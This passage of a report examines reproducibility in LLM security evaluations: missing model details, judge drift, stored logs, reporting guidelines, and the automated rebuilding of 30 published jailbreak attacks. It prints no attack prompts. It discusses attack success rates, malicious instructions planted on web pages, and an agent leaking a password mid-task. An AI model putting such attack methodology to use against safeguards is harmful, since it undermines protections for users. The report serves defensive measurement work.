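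Batzner and colleagues, by contrast, require very little information for each result in their database, so that it can include existing results from papers and leaderboards. As a result, 98% of the rows don't identify the platform or provider that ran the model. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of rows include the temperature and 30% the number of samples. Strict rules are better for a team's own new runs, because the team can still fill in missing information when a check fails, but a database of old results would have to reject nearly everything under such rules.

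No validator can tell whether a well-formed value is true. If someone types in the hash of the wrong commit, the row passes.

### Why a rerun gives 31 instead of 18

Suppose the same team repeats the run in September with the same 100 requests, and 31 succeed. Of these, 11 also succeeded in June and 20 are new, while 7 of the June successes now fail. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for 20 new successes and 7 new failures. That is good evidence of a change, but a team that reruns fifty unchanged rows should expect about one result like this by chance. The checks below are roughly in order of the effort they take.

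The evaluator can first recompute the June score from the stored verdicts. If the result isn't 18, the published number was wrong. The evaluator can then score both sets of responses with the same version of the scoring code, so that a change in the parser or the averaging can't explain any remaining difference. Comparing the dataset hashes and the prompts as sent shows whether the model received the same text both times.

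The responses are also worth checking. In the HELM comparison by Batzner and colleagues, the Pythia models' official responses on one reasoning benchmark were empty and scored zero. In the repeat, the same models produced text and scored slightly above zero. An attack evaluation would probably count an empty response as a refusal, so a faulty run could make a model look safe.

Recomputing metrics from someone else's log carries a security risk. If a metric is defined in the original evaluator's task file, Inspect may have to import that file, which runs its code. UK AISI advises users to allow this only for logs they trust.

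The evaluator can next send the 100 old responses to the present judge, which takes 100 short calls. The judge is a likely cause of the difference, because the team called it by an alias. If the present judge marks the same 18 responses as successes, a change in the judge can't explain the difference. If it marks 30, the change in the judge explains nearly all of it.

An intermediate result is harder to interpret. Suppose the present judge scores 22 of the June responses as successes, and the comparison with September then shows 17 new successes and 8 lost ones. The exact p-value is 0.11, so the judge accounts for part of the difference and chance could account for the rest. Scoring the old responses twice with the present judge shows how much its verdicts vary on the same responses.

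Comparing the commits and settings usually takes a person more time. If both runs used the same commit and neither had uncommitted changes, the files in the repository can't be the cause, but installed packages and ignored files still can. If the commits differ, `git diff` lists the changes. For an Inspect run, `inspect log export-config` extracts the task, model and settings from the old log into a file that can start a new run, but the evaluator still has to check out the old commit separately. Two identical command lines may also have different effects if a default has changed, so *JudgeArena* stores each key setting's run-time value, including defaults.

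If the old record has only a task version, Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to find the code. For example, MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, went from version 3-A to 4-B within a week in February 2026, and one change was a new time limit for each sample. To run 3-A, the user finds the commit that introduced 4-B and uses the one before it. That is the last commit with version 3-A, but it may not be the one the original evaluator ran.

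The evaluator can quickly compare the served-model strings. If they differ, a new model version is the most likely explanation. If they match, the evaluator can rule out a reported version change but not a new filter. Comparing the strings response by response is best, because a fallback model may have produced most of the 20 new successes.

Anchor prompts can reveal that a model changed while its identifier stayed the same, provided the team also ran them in June. Running ten prompts 20 times each takes 200 calls on each date. At success rates near 50%, the 95% margin for the difference between the two dates is about 10 points. An unchanged result makes a general shift of 13 points unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller shift or a change that affects only requests unlike the anchors.

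The check that takes the most computation is to repeat the evaluation with newly sampled responses, for instance five more runs of all 100 requests. The evaluator has to turn off any response cache first, because with lm-eval's `use_cache` option on, a rerun can return stored responses from an earlier date under a new start time. The September run shouldn't count towards the new average, because its unusual result prompted the check.

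If the five runs average 25%, chance is enough to explain the difference, since 18% and 31% are both within two standard errors of that rate for a single run. If they average 31%, chance is much less likely, because the 95% Wilson interval for the June result ends at 26.7%. The five runs measure only the present system, though, and nobody can collect more responses from June.

Suppose the new average is 31%, the anchor results have also shifted, and the judge, code, settings and served-model string are the same. The best remaining explanation is a change in the provider's system, but the evaluator can't tell which component changed. An outdated package or another unrecorded difference on the evaluator's machine could also be the cause.

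Gaps in the June record would leave more explanations open.

| Missing from the June record | Explanations that the evaluator can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| Item identifiers and dataset hash | Easier requests in September, or a more compliant model |
| Responses | A more lenient judge, or a more compliant model |
| The judge's served model and prompt hash | A new judge model, or a new judge prompt |
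| Dirty flag | An uncommitted edit in June, or a change at the provider |
| Served-model string | A new model version, or a new filter around the old one |
| Dates | A change that the provider announced before the first run, or one between the two runs |
| Anchor results | A change at the provider, or an unrecorded one on the evaluator's machine |

Batzner and colleagues also found small differences in their HELM comparison that remained after they had accounted for mismatched items, empty responses and random sampling. They note that item-level records can reveal such differences but can't always identify the cause if details of how the model was served are missing.

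### Large, confidential and harmful logs

The 100 prompts and responses in the example probably take up less than a megabyte. Agent logs are much larger, and UK AISI mentions files of several gigabytes. An agent typically sends the whole conversation so far with every call, so a log that stores each request in full repeats the early messages many times. If every call adds one message, 100 calls contain 5,050 messages, of which only 100 are different. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored repeated messages once and used better compression, which typically shrinks agent benchmark logs to about a tenth their former size.

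Inspect also saves space by keeping the raw requests and replies for only the first few calls to each model and any calls that fail. These records show whether the temperature setting was sent to the model, but not whether every later request was the same. Inspect has an option to store every raw request and reply.

Logs can change after a run. Inspect lets users correct a score and keeps the old value with the author and reason for the change. Someone can also accidentally overwrite a whole file in shared storage. A hash in the row, such as `outputs_sha256`, reveals either kind of change if the evaluator stores the row separately from the log.

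Some evaluators can't publish everything they store. For *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), the result files stay on the researchers' machines by default, though the researchers may share redacted copies. Others can use the public repository to rerun the benchmark, but not to replay a particular archived result.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) comes with the text of the judge's verdicts but not the prompts or the judge's configuration. A script recomputes all 1,642 candidate scores from the verdicts. To query the judge again, a reader has to rebuild its set-up from the public sources the paper names.

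The release for *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) includes a table of the models' yes-or-no votes and a hash of the file containing their raw responses, but not the responses themselves. Readers can recompute the results that depend on the votes, but can't check whether the software extracted each vote correctly or confirm which model answered.

A published hash doesn't hide text that people can guess. If a response is a single letter from A to D, anyone can hash all four letters and see which hash matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and can give an auditor the string along with the file.

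In an attack evaluation, the successful responses may contain instructions that the model should have refused to give. The evaluator could publish the 82 responses that the judge marked as failed attacks and withhold the other 18. Someone should read the 82 before publication, because judges miss some successes. Outsiders couldn't send the withheld responses to another judge, so they couldn't tell a change in the judge from a change in the model. If the evaluator gives a few reviewers or auditors access to the full log, they can make that check without the harmful text being published.

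## What AI security papers report

Suppose a paper reports that an attack succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts on a hosted model, and a reader who tries it six months later succeeds in only 5 of 100. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The provider may have fixed the weakness, possibly because of the paper. The original claim may have been wrong, for example because the judge counted harmless responses as successes. Or the reader may have reached a different system, such as another snapshot of the model.

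If a published attack fails when a reader tries it because the provider fixed the weakness, the provider's users are safer, but other models may still have it. If it fails because the original claim was wrong, nobody needs a defence against it. If it fails because the reader reached a different system, the one in the paper may still be vulnerable. Security papers are especially prone to this uncertainty because publishing an attack gives the provider a reason to block it. Evertz and colleagues point out that vendors often harden their models against attacks, which can change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

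A change at the provider can also distort a comparison within one paper. If researchers test a model in May and test it again with their own defence in August, anything the provider fixed in between will look like an effect of the defence. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety filters placed in front of models, compared two ways of testing the same defence, using results from May for one and August for the other. On four combinations of model and attack, the results differed by 33 to 60 percentage points. When the researchers collected both sets again in a single campaign, the differences were 23 to 49 points. The effect was real, but the first figures had probably overstated it, perhaps partly because of the months between the two collections.

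### How often papers identify the model

Evertz and colleagues measured how often security papers identify their models precisely enough for others to find them. They searched four security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS) and four software-engineering conferences (ICSE, FSE, ISSTA and ASE) for security papers from 2023 and 2024 that depended on a language model. Keyword searches found more than 1,000 candidates, and manual review left 72. About half of these test the security or safety of language models themselves, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities.

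Two reviewers from a team of fifteen independently labelled each paper for nine common pitfalls, then discussed their disagreements. Only 25 of the 648 labels needed discussion in a larger group.

Missing model details were the most common pitfall. They affected 53 of the 72 papers (73.6%) throughout and some of the models in another 9 (12.5%), so at most 10 papers identified every model. None of the 62 affected papers discussed the omission. By contrast, researchers discussed another pitfall, using a language model to label data without checking the labels, in 60% of cases.

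Under the labelling rules, a paper had to give the snapshot of a hosted model and say whether the researchers used the API or the website. For a local model, it had to give the commit and the quantization level. If any of these details was missing, the reviewers labelled the pitfall fully present. They chose "partly present" only when the details were complete for some models and incomplete for others. They made an exception for models that a reader could identify anyway, for instance because only one commit existed when the paper came out.

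A paper that gives a Llama model's commit hash but not its quantization level therefore gets the same label as one that gives only the name "GPT-4". The 73.6% is the share of papers with at least one such gap. The share whose model nobody could identify may be much lower, but the published totals don't list it separately.

The reviewers agreed fairly well on this label. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69, compared with an average of 0.55 over all nine pitfalls. But outsiders would have to review the papers again to check the labels. Evertz and colleagues don't say which paper has which pitfall, to avoid damaging reputations, and they offer to discuss individual labels only with the researchers concerned.

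The study checked only one of the five fields, the model identifier, so it doesn't show how many papers left out the seed, sample size, date or code revision. Reporting may have improved since 2024.

In an audit published in July 2026, Pattnayak and Bhatia examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on pipelines, systems in which a language model also retrieves documents, uses tools or passes its output to another prompt. The papers were not limited to security. Controls on randomness, which presumably include seeds, were missing from 75% of the papers, and intermediate traces were missing from 61%.

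A trace records the steps between the input and the final answer. It matters for attacks on agents because an agent may send a password to a stranger halfway through a task and then produce an ordinary final answer. A reader who has only that answer can't tell whether the attack worked.

No whole number of papers out of 55 rounds to 61%, so the audit may have left some papers out of that count, perhaps because they had no intermediate steps to record. The 75% could also include papers on hosted models that don't accept a seed, where researchers could only report that they couldn't set one.

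### What the guidelines ask for

The software-engineering guidelines by Baltes and colleagues (first submitted in August 2025, last revised in June 2026) require researchers to report the exact model version, the date of the study and every setting they configured that affects the output. The guidelines also recommend reporting the settings left at their defaults, since defaults can change, along with any checksums or fingerprints and the quantization method.

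The three-sentence sample statement in the guidelines specifies GPT-4 in version 0125-Preview on Microsoft's Azure cloud, a temperature of 0.7, a top_p of 0.8, a limit of 512 tokens, the seed 23487, the date 10 January 2025 and the fingerprint fp_6b68a8204b. With these details, a reader can request the same snapshot with the same settings for as long as Microsoft offers it. The fingerprint is less useful because, as Baltes and colleagues note, nobody can go back to the system behind an old fingerprint.

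The sample statement omits the number of trials and the version of the researchers' own program. A separate guideline requires researchers to publish all their prompts and state which prompt went to which model version. It also recommends releasing their source code where legally possible. If they release it without a commit hash, readers still have to guess which version of the code produced the numbers.

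Pattnayak and Bhatia propose a reporting card for pipeline evaluations, with a checklist for authors and reviewers. The card covers the minimum needed to reproduce and validate a result, which they note often includes the prompts, the judge's configuration, the intermediate traces and a snapshot of the retrieved documents. The snapshot matters when a test places a malicious instruction on a web page, because the page may change before a rerun.

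Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe PromptSecurity, a platform for testing attacks and defences that keeps an audit record of every experiment. They write an experiment as

⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩

where M is the target model, A the attack, D the defence, S the sample of requests and J the judge. Each letter includes the settings, so the same model at two temperatures counts as two different values of M. Results are directly comparable only if all the components and relevant settings match, apart from the one under study. To measure what a defence does, for example, a researcher changes D and keeps the other four the same. If the judge changes too, the difference could come from either.

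Hong and colleagues tested 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence on 100 harmful requests each, and published all 166,200 output records. The records contain the prompts, responses, judge's decisions, settings, dataset identifiers, query counts, running time and timestamps.

One AI security paper describes its results for hosted models as "timestamp-anchored measurements" rather than permanent properties of the model. An attack success rate describes what a service returned under a certain name on a certain date. This is the right way to read such a number, but it means a later rerun can't refute a mistaken result, because the claim is about a past date. Only the stored responses can expose the mistake, which makes them more important for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

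The table compares the advice on model details from Evertz and colleagues, the guideline on models from Baltes and colleagues and the PromptSecurity record.

| Field | Advice for security papers | Software-engineering guideline on models | PromptSecurity record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Exact identifier and access method; commit and quantization for open-weight models | Exact version required; quantization recommended | Provider and model identifier |
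| Seed | Only as part of the decoding settings | Required if the researchers set one | Part of the settings; 42 wherever the interface accepts a seed |
| Sample size | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Can be counted from the records |
| Date | Date of access | Date of the study | Timestamps |
| Code revision | Release of scripts, without a revision | Not mentioned; another guideline recommends releasing the code | Not listed |

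All three papers recommend recording the model and the date, but none recommends recording the code revision. This is odd, since the revision is usually the easiest field for software to fill in.

### What artifact evaluation can check

Guidelines work only if researchers follow them. Some conferences also have a committee test the code and data behind a paper, which is called artifact evaluation. An appendix that Evertz and colleagues wrote for one such committee shows what these committees can check.

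The appendix links to a permanent archive of the code and describes the hardware and software it needs. It then lists five claims from the paper and the experiment that supports each one. Each experiment takes about ten minutes of a person's time and between five minutes and five days of computing time. Committees without GPUs can use reduced versions of the longest experiments, which show that the code runs but do not reproduce the exact results.

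The committee's results should match the paper's more closely for some experiments than for others. One experiment only counts the program functions that exceed a certain length, and every number in it should match exactly. For the attacks on OpenAI's snapshots, the committee only has to find that snapshots of the same model differ in how well they resist. The artifact could pass even if every attack success rate had changed since the paper. This standard is reasonable for the claim that snapshots differ, but meeting it doesn't confirm any single rate in the paper's tables.

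A successful run also doesn't show that the archived version of the code produced the published numbers. To check that, the committee would need a commit hash stored with the results. The committee also has to run the code while the models are still available, using accounts with several providers. Recomputing the published rates from stored responses would cost less and still be possible years later.

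### One manifest from August 2026

Zhang and colleagues kept an unusually detailed record and documented its faults. Each cell in their results is one combination of conditions, such as a model, a defence and an attack, usually tested on 100 requests. For every cell, their program writes a file with the Git commit, the decoding settings, the judge model, a hash of the judge's configuration, the benchmark and the range of requests. The folder's name contains the time of collection. A script then builds a manifest from these files, so nobody has to enter the values by hand. The manifest covers 180 cells from seven campaigns between 6 and 10 August 2026. Readers can recompute every table and figure from the stored verdicts on an ordinary processor.

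Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so there is no sampling seed. The one seed they report, 20260821, is for the random resampling used to compute some confidence intervals.

Greedy decoding didn't make the results repeatable. In the May campaign, ten cells happened to send a model exactly the same requests as ten other cells. None of GPT-4o mini's responses matched their counterparts byte for byte, while all of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's did. Even on those identical Gemini responses, the judge's verdicts differed for 3 of 100 in one pair of cells and 7 of 100 in the other. Across all ten pairs, up to 28 of the 100 verdicts in a pair differed, but the differences mostly cancelled out, so no success rate changed by more than 7 points.

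Zhang and colleagues ran the open-weight models with greedy decoding on whichever of several types of GPU was free. Greedy decoding still depends on how the GPU rounds, so it is weak support for their claim that the type of GPU can't affect their results.

The manifest lists a sample size of 100 for every cell except one, which has 99. The missing request hardly changes that cell's rate, but it leaves one request without a match when a reader compares that cell with another request by request.

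The judge is listed as gpt-5-mini, with a hash of its configuration. The hash would change if the judge's prompt or settings changed, but not if a different model were served under the same name.

The commit is the weakest field because, although every cell records one, every cell also has a flag showing that the code contained uncommitted changes. Zhang and colleagues admit that the commit therefore identifies only the version they started from, and they treat the released code archive as authoritative. They also say that where a campaign has several commits, these differ only in analysis or configuration code. Readers with the repository could check this for the committed files, but the uncommitted edits could have been in any file. Dependencies are also specified as version ranges, so two installations from the same files may differ.

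Because the researchers had stored the tested models' responses, they could change the judge without querying those models again. They had scored the May results with gpt-5-nano and later rescored all of them with gpt-5-mini. The new judge was stricter, lowering the attack success rate by 6.8 points on average over 60 cells and by 22 points in one of them. The researchers could not have collected new responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, because Google had retired it by August. For the same reason, two entries for this model are blank in a table that compares the May results with new ones.

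### The drift band

Zhang and colleagues collected 18 cells on more than one day with the same configuration. Success rates differed between days by 0 to 10 points, with a median of 2, and about nine in ten differed by 6 points or less. The researchers call this range a drift band and treat any smaller effect as only suggestive.

"Drift" may be the wrong word, because most of the drift band could be ordinary variation between runs, without any change at the provider. The ten pairs of cells with identical requests differed by 0 to 7 points, also with a median of 2, and the researchers attribute those differences to ordinary variation. The band is still useful to someone who repeats one of these cells, because a result 8 points away from the published one is no reason to suspect a mistake. However, the band is based on only 18 cells, and the researchers hadn't planned the repeats.

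The first attempt to measure the band found apparent changes of 43, 44 and 51 points, but these came from comparing different experiments. Some cells included an extra system message that the program stored outside the defence's configuration, so two cells with identical recorded configurations used different prompts. In other cases, two folders with the same name for a processing step held different versions of the input. A hash of each request exactly as the program sent it would have distinguished these cells.

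Zhang and colleagues also planned a full repeat of their main experiment, with 32 cells. Before starting, they decided to compare the difference in results between two ways of testing each defence. Of the 12 differences, 11 changed by no more than 10 points, and the median change was 3. The other fell from 23 points to 10.

This is good evidence that the main pattern wasn't a chance result of one run. It provides little evidence about change over time, because the first collection took place on 8 and 9 August and the repeat on 9 and 10 August. Both also used open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves, so no provider could have changed the models in between.

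### How closely published results reproduce

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their original papers, then compared the success rates with the published ones. These are replications in this report's terms because the code was new. The agents could consult the official code for 22 attacks and had only the paper for the other 8. The tests used the same dataset, target model, settings and judge as the original wherever possible.

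On average, the new success rates were only 0.26 points higher than the published ones, mostly because increases and decreases cancelled out: 16 attacks did better than in the paper and 14 did worse. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, and the average absolute difference was 5.7 points.

Some of the difference between the paired results is certainly chance. Two independent runs of 100 attempts would differ by 5.6 percentage points on average if the true success rate were 50% in both, and by 3.4 points if it were 90%. How much of the difference chance leaves unexplained depends on the sample size behind each pair of results.

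The procedure also favoured high results. If a rebuilt attack's success rate fell more than 10 points short of the original paper's, Fang and colleagues had a second agent look for faults and repair the code, and they kept the repaired version unless it did worse. They did not do this when the success rate was too high. This is a sensible way to build a working collection of attacks, because a rebuilt attack that does badly often has a bug, but it is a less convincing test of published claims. If an original paper had exaggerated its success rate, the second agent would have treated the shortfall as a fault in the new code and tried to fix it.

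Even so, only two attacks had success rates more than 10 points below the published figures. This suggests that most of the published rates still held for the models tested, and that providers had not quietly fixed those weaknesses.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the software-engineering check, in which none of the five packages that ran could fully reproduce the original results. The two studies set different standards. Fang and colleagues count a replication as a success if it comes within 6 points of the original, but the same replication could fail a test that requires identical numbers. They also repaired code that didn't work, so they measured whether an attack can be reproduced at all, with some effort.

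Some papers omitted decoding settings, rules for retrying failed requests or details of the software, which made the comparison less precise. Fang and colleagues therefore present the differences as estimates under matched settings. The agents took only 28 minutes on average to rebuild an attack, so the missing settings are a bigger obstacle to replication than the programming.

### Objections to fuller reporting

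Fuller reporting takes time and space. Baltes and colleagues set out eight guidelines for software-engineering research, some of them long. They also cite a rival set by Navarro and colleagues, for research on human–computer interaction, which gives more weight to authors' time, costs and page limits. It asks researchers to disclose prompts only to the extent that the prompts are central to their claims. But reviewers seem to want the information. Korn and colleagues surveyed 105 programme committee members, and the items that respondents considered essential matched what the software-engineering guidelines already require.

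The five fields also take little work to report. The evaluation program can write all of them to a file, as the August manifest shows, and the paper can cite that file. Documenting how prompts developed, or having people check a judge's verdicts, takes far more.

Misuse is a more serious concern in security than elsewhere because attackers can use both the prompts that get past a model's safeguards and the harmful responses. Researchers can restrict access to these and publish the rest, since a seed, sample size, date and commit hash reveal nothing about how an attack works. The model identifier is a harder case because attackers can learn from it which version is vulnerable, but that version's users need to know too. If the provider hasn't yet fixed the weakness, researchers can record the identifier now and publish it after the fix.

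Baltes and colleagues say that researchers who use closed models should report what they can see and acknowledge the rest. This is their reply to the possible objection that a precise identifier is pointless when the provider can change the filters at any time. Evertz and colleagues follow this practice in their tables, which list the quantization of OpenAI's models as "not disclosed by provider". This is better than a blank because readers know that the researchers didn't forget to report it.

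Baltes and colleagues also recommend including an open model as a baseline, which would help explain the attack's drop from 40% to 5%. Suppose the original paper had also tested an open-weight model and recorded its commit. If a rerun reproduces the old result on that model but not on the hosted one, the code and the judge are probably working, and the hosted system has probably changed. If the result drops on both, the code, the judge or the original claim is suspect.

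People can also complete a checklist without providing the information it is meant to collect. All 180 cells in the August manifest have a commit hash, which would satisfy a form that required only a hash, but none of the hashes identifies the exact code that ran. Evertz and colleagues say their own guidelines are not a fixed checklist. There is also no evidence yet that guidelines improve reporting in security, since the 72 papers in their study all appeared before the software-engineering guidelines.

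Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to check the appendices for missing version details, to request a minor revision if the details aren't there, and to reject a paper only if the omissions hide deeper problems. This works well when the researchers have the details but left them out of the paper. If their software never saved the date or the served-model string, a revision can't recover it, and they would have to rerun the evaluation on whatever system the provider now offers.
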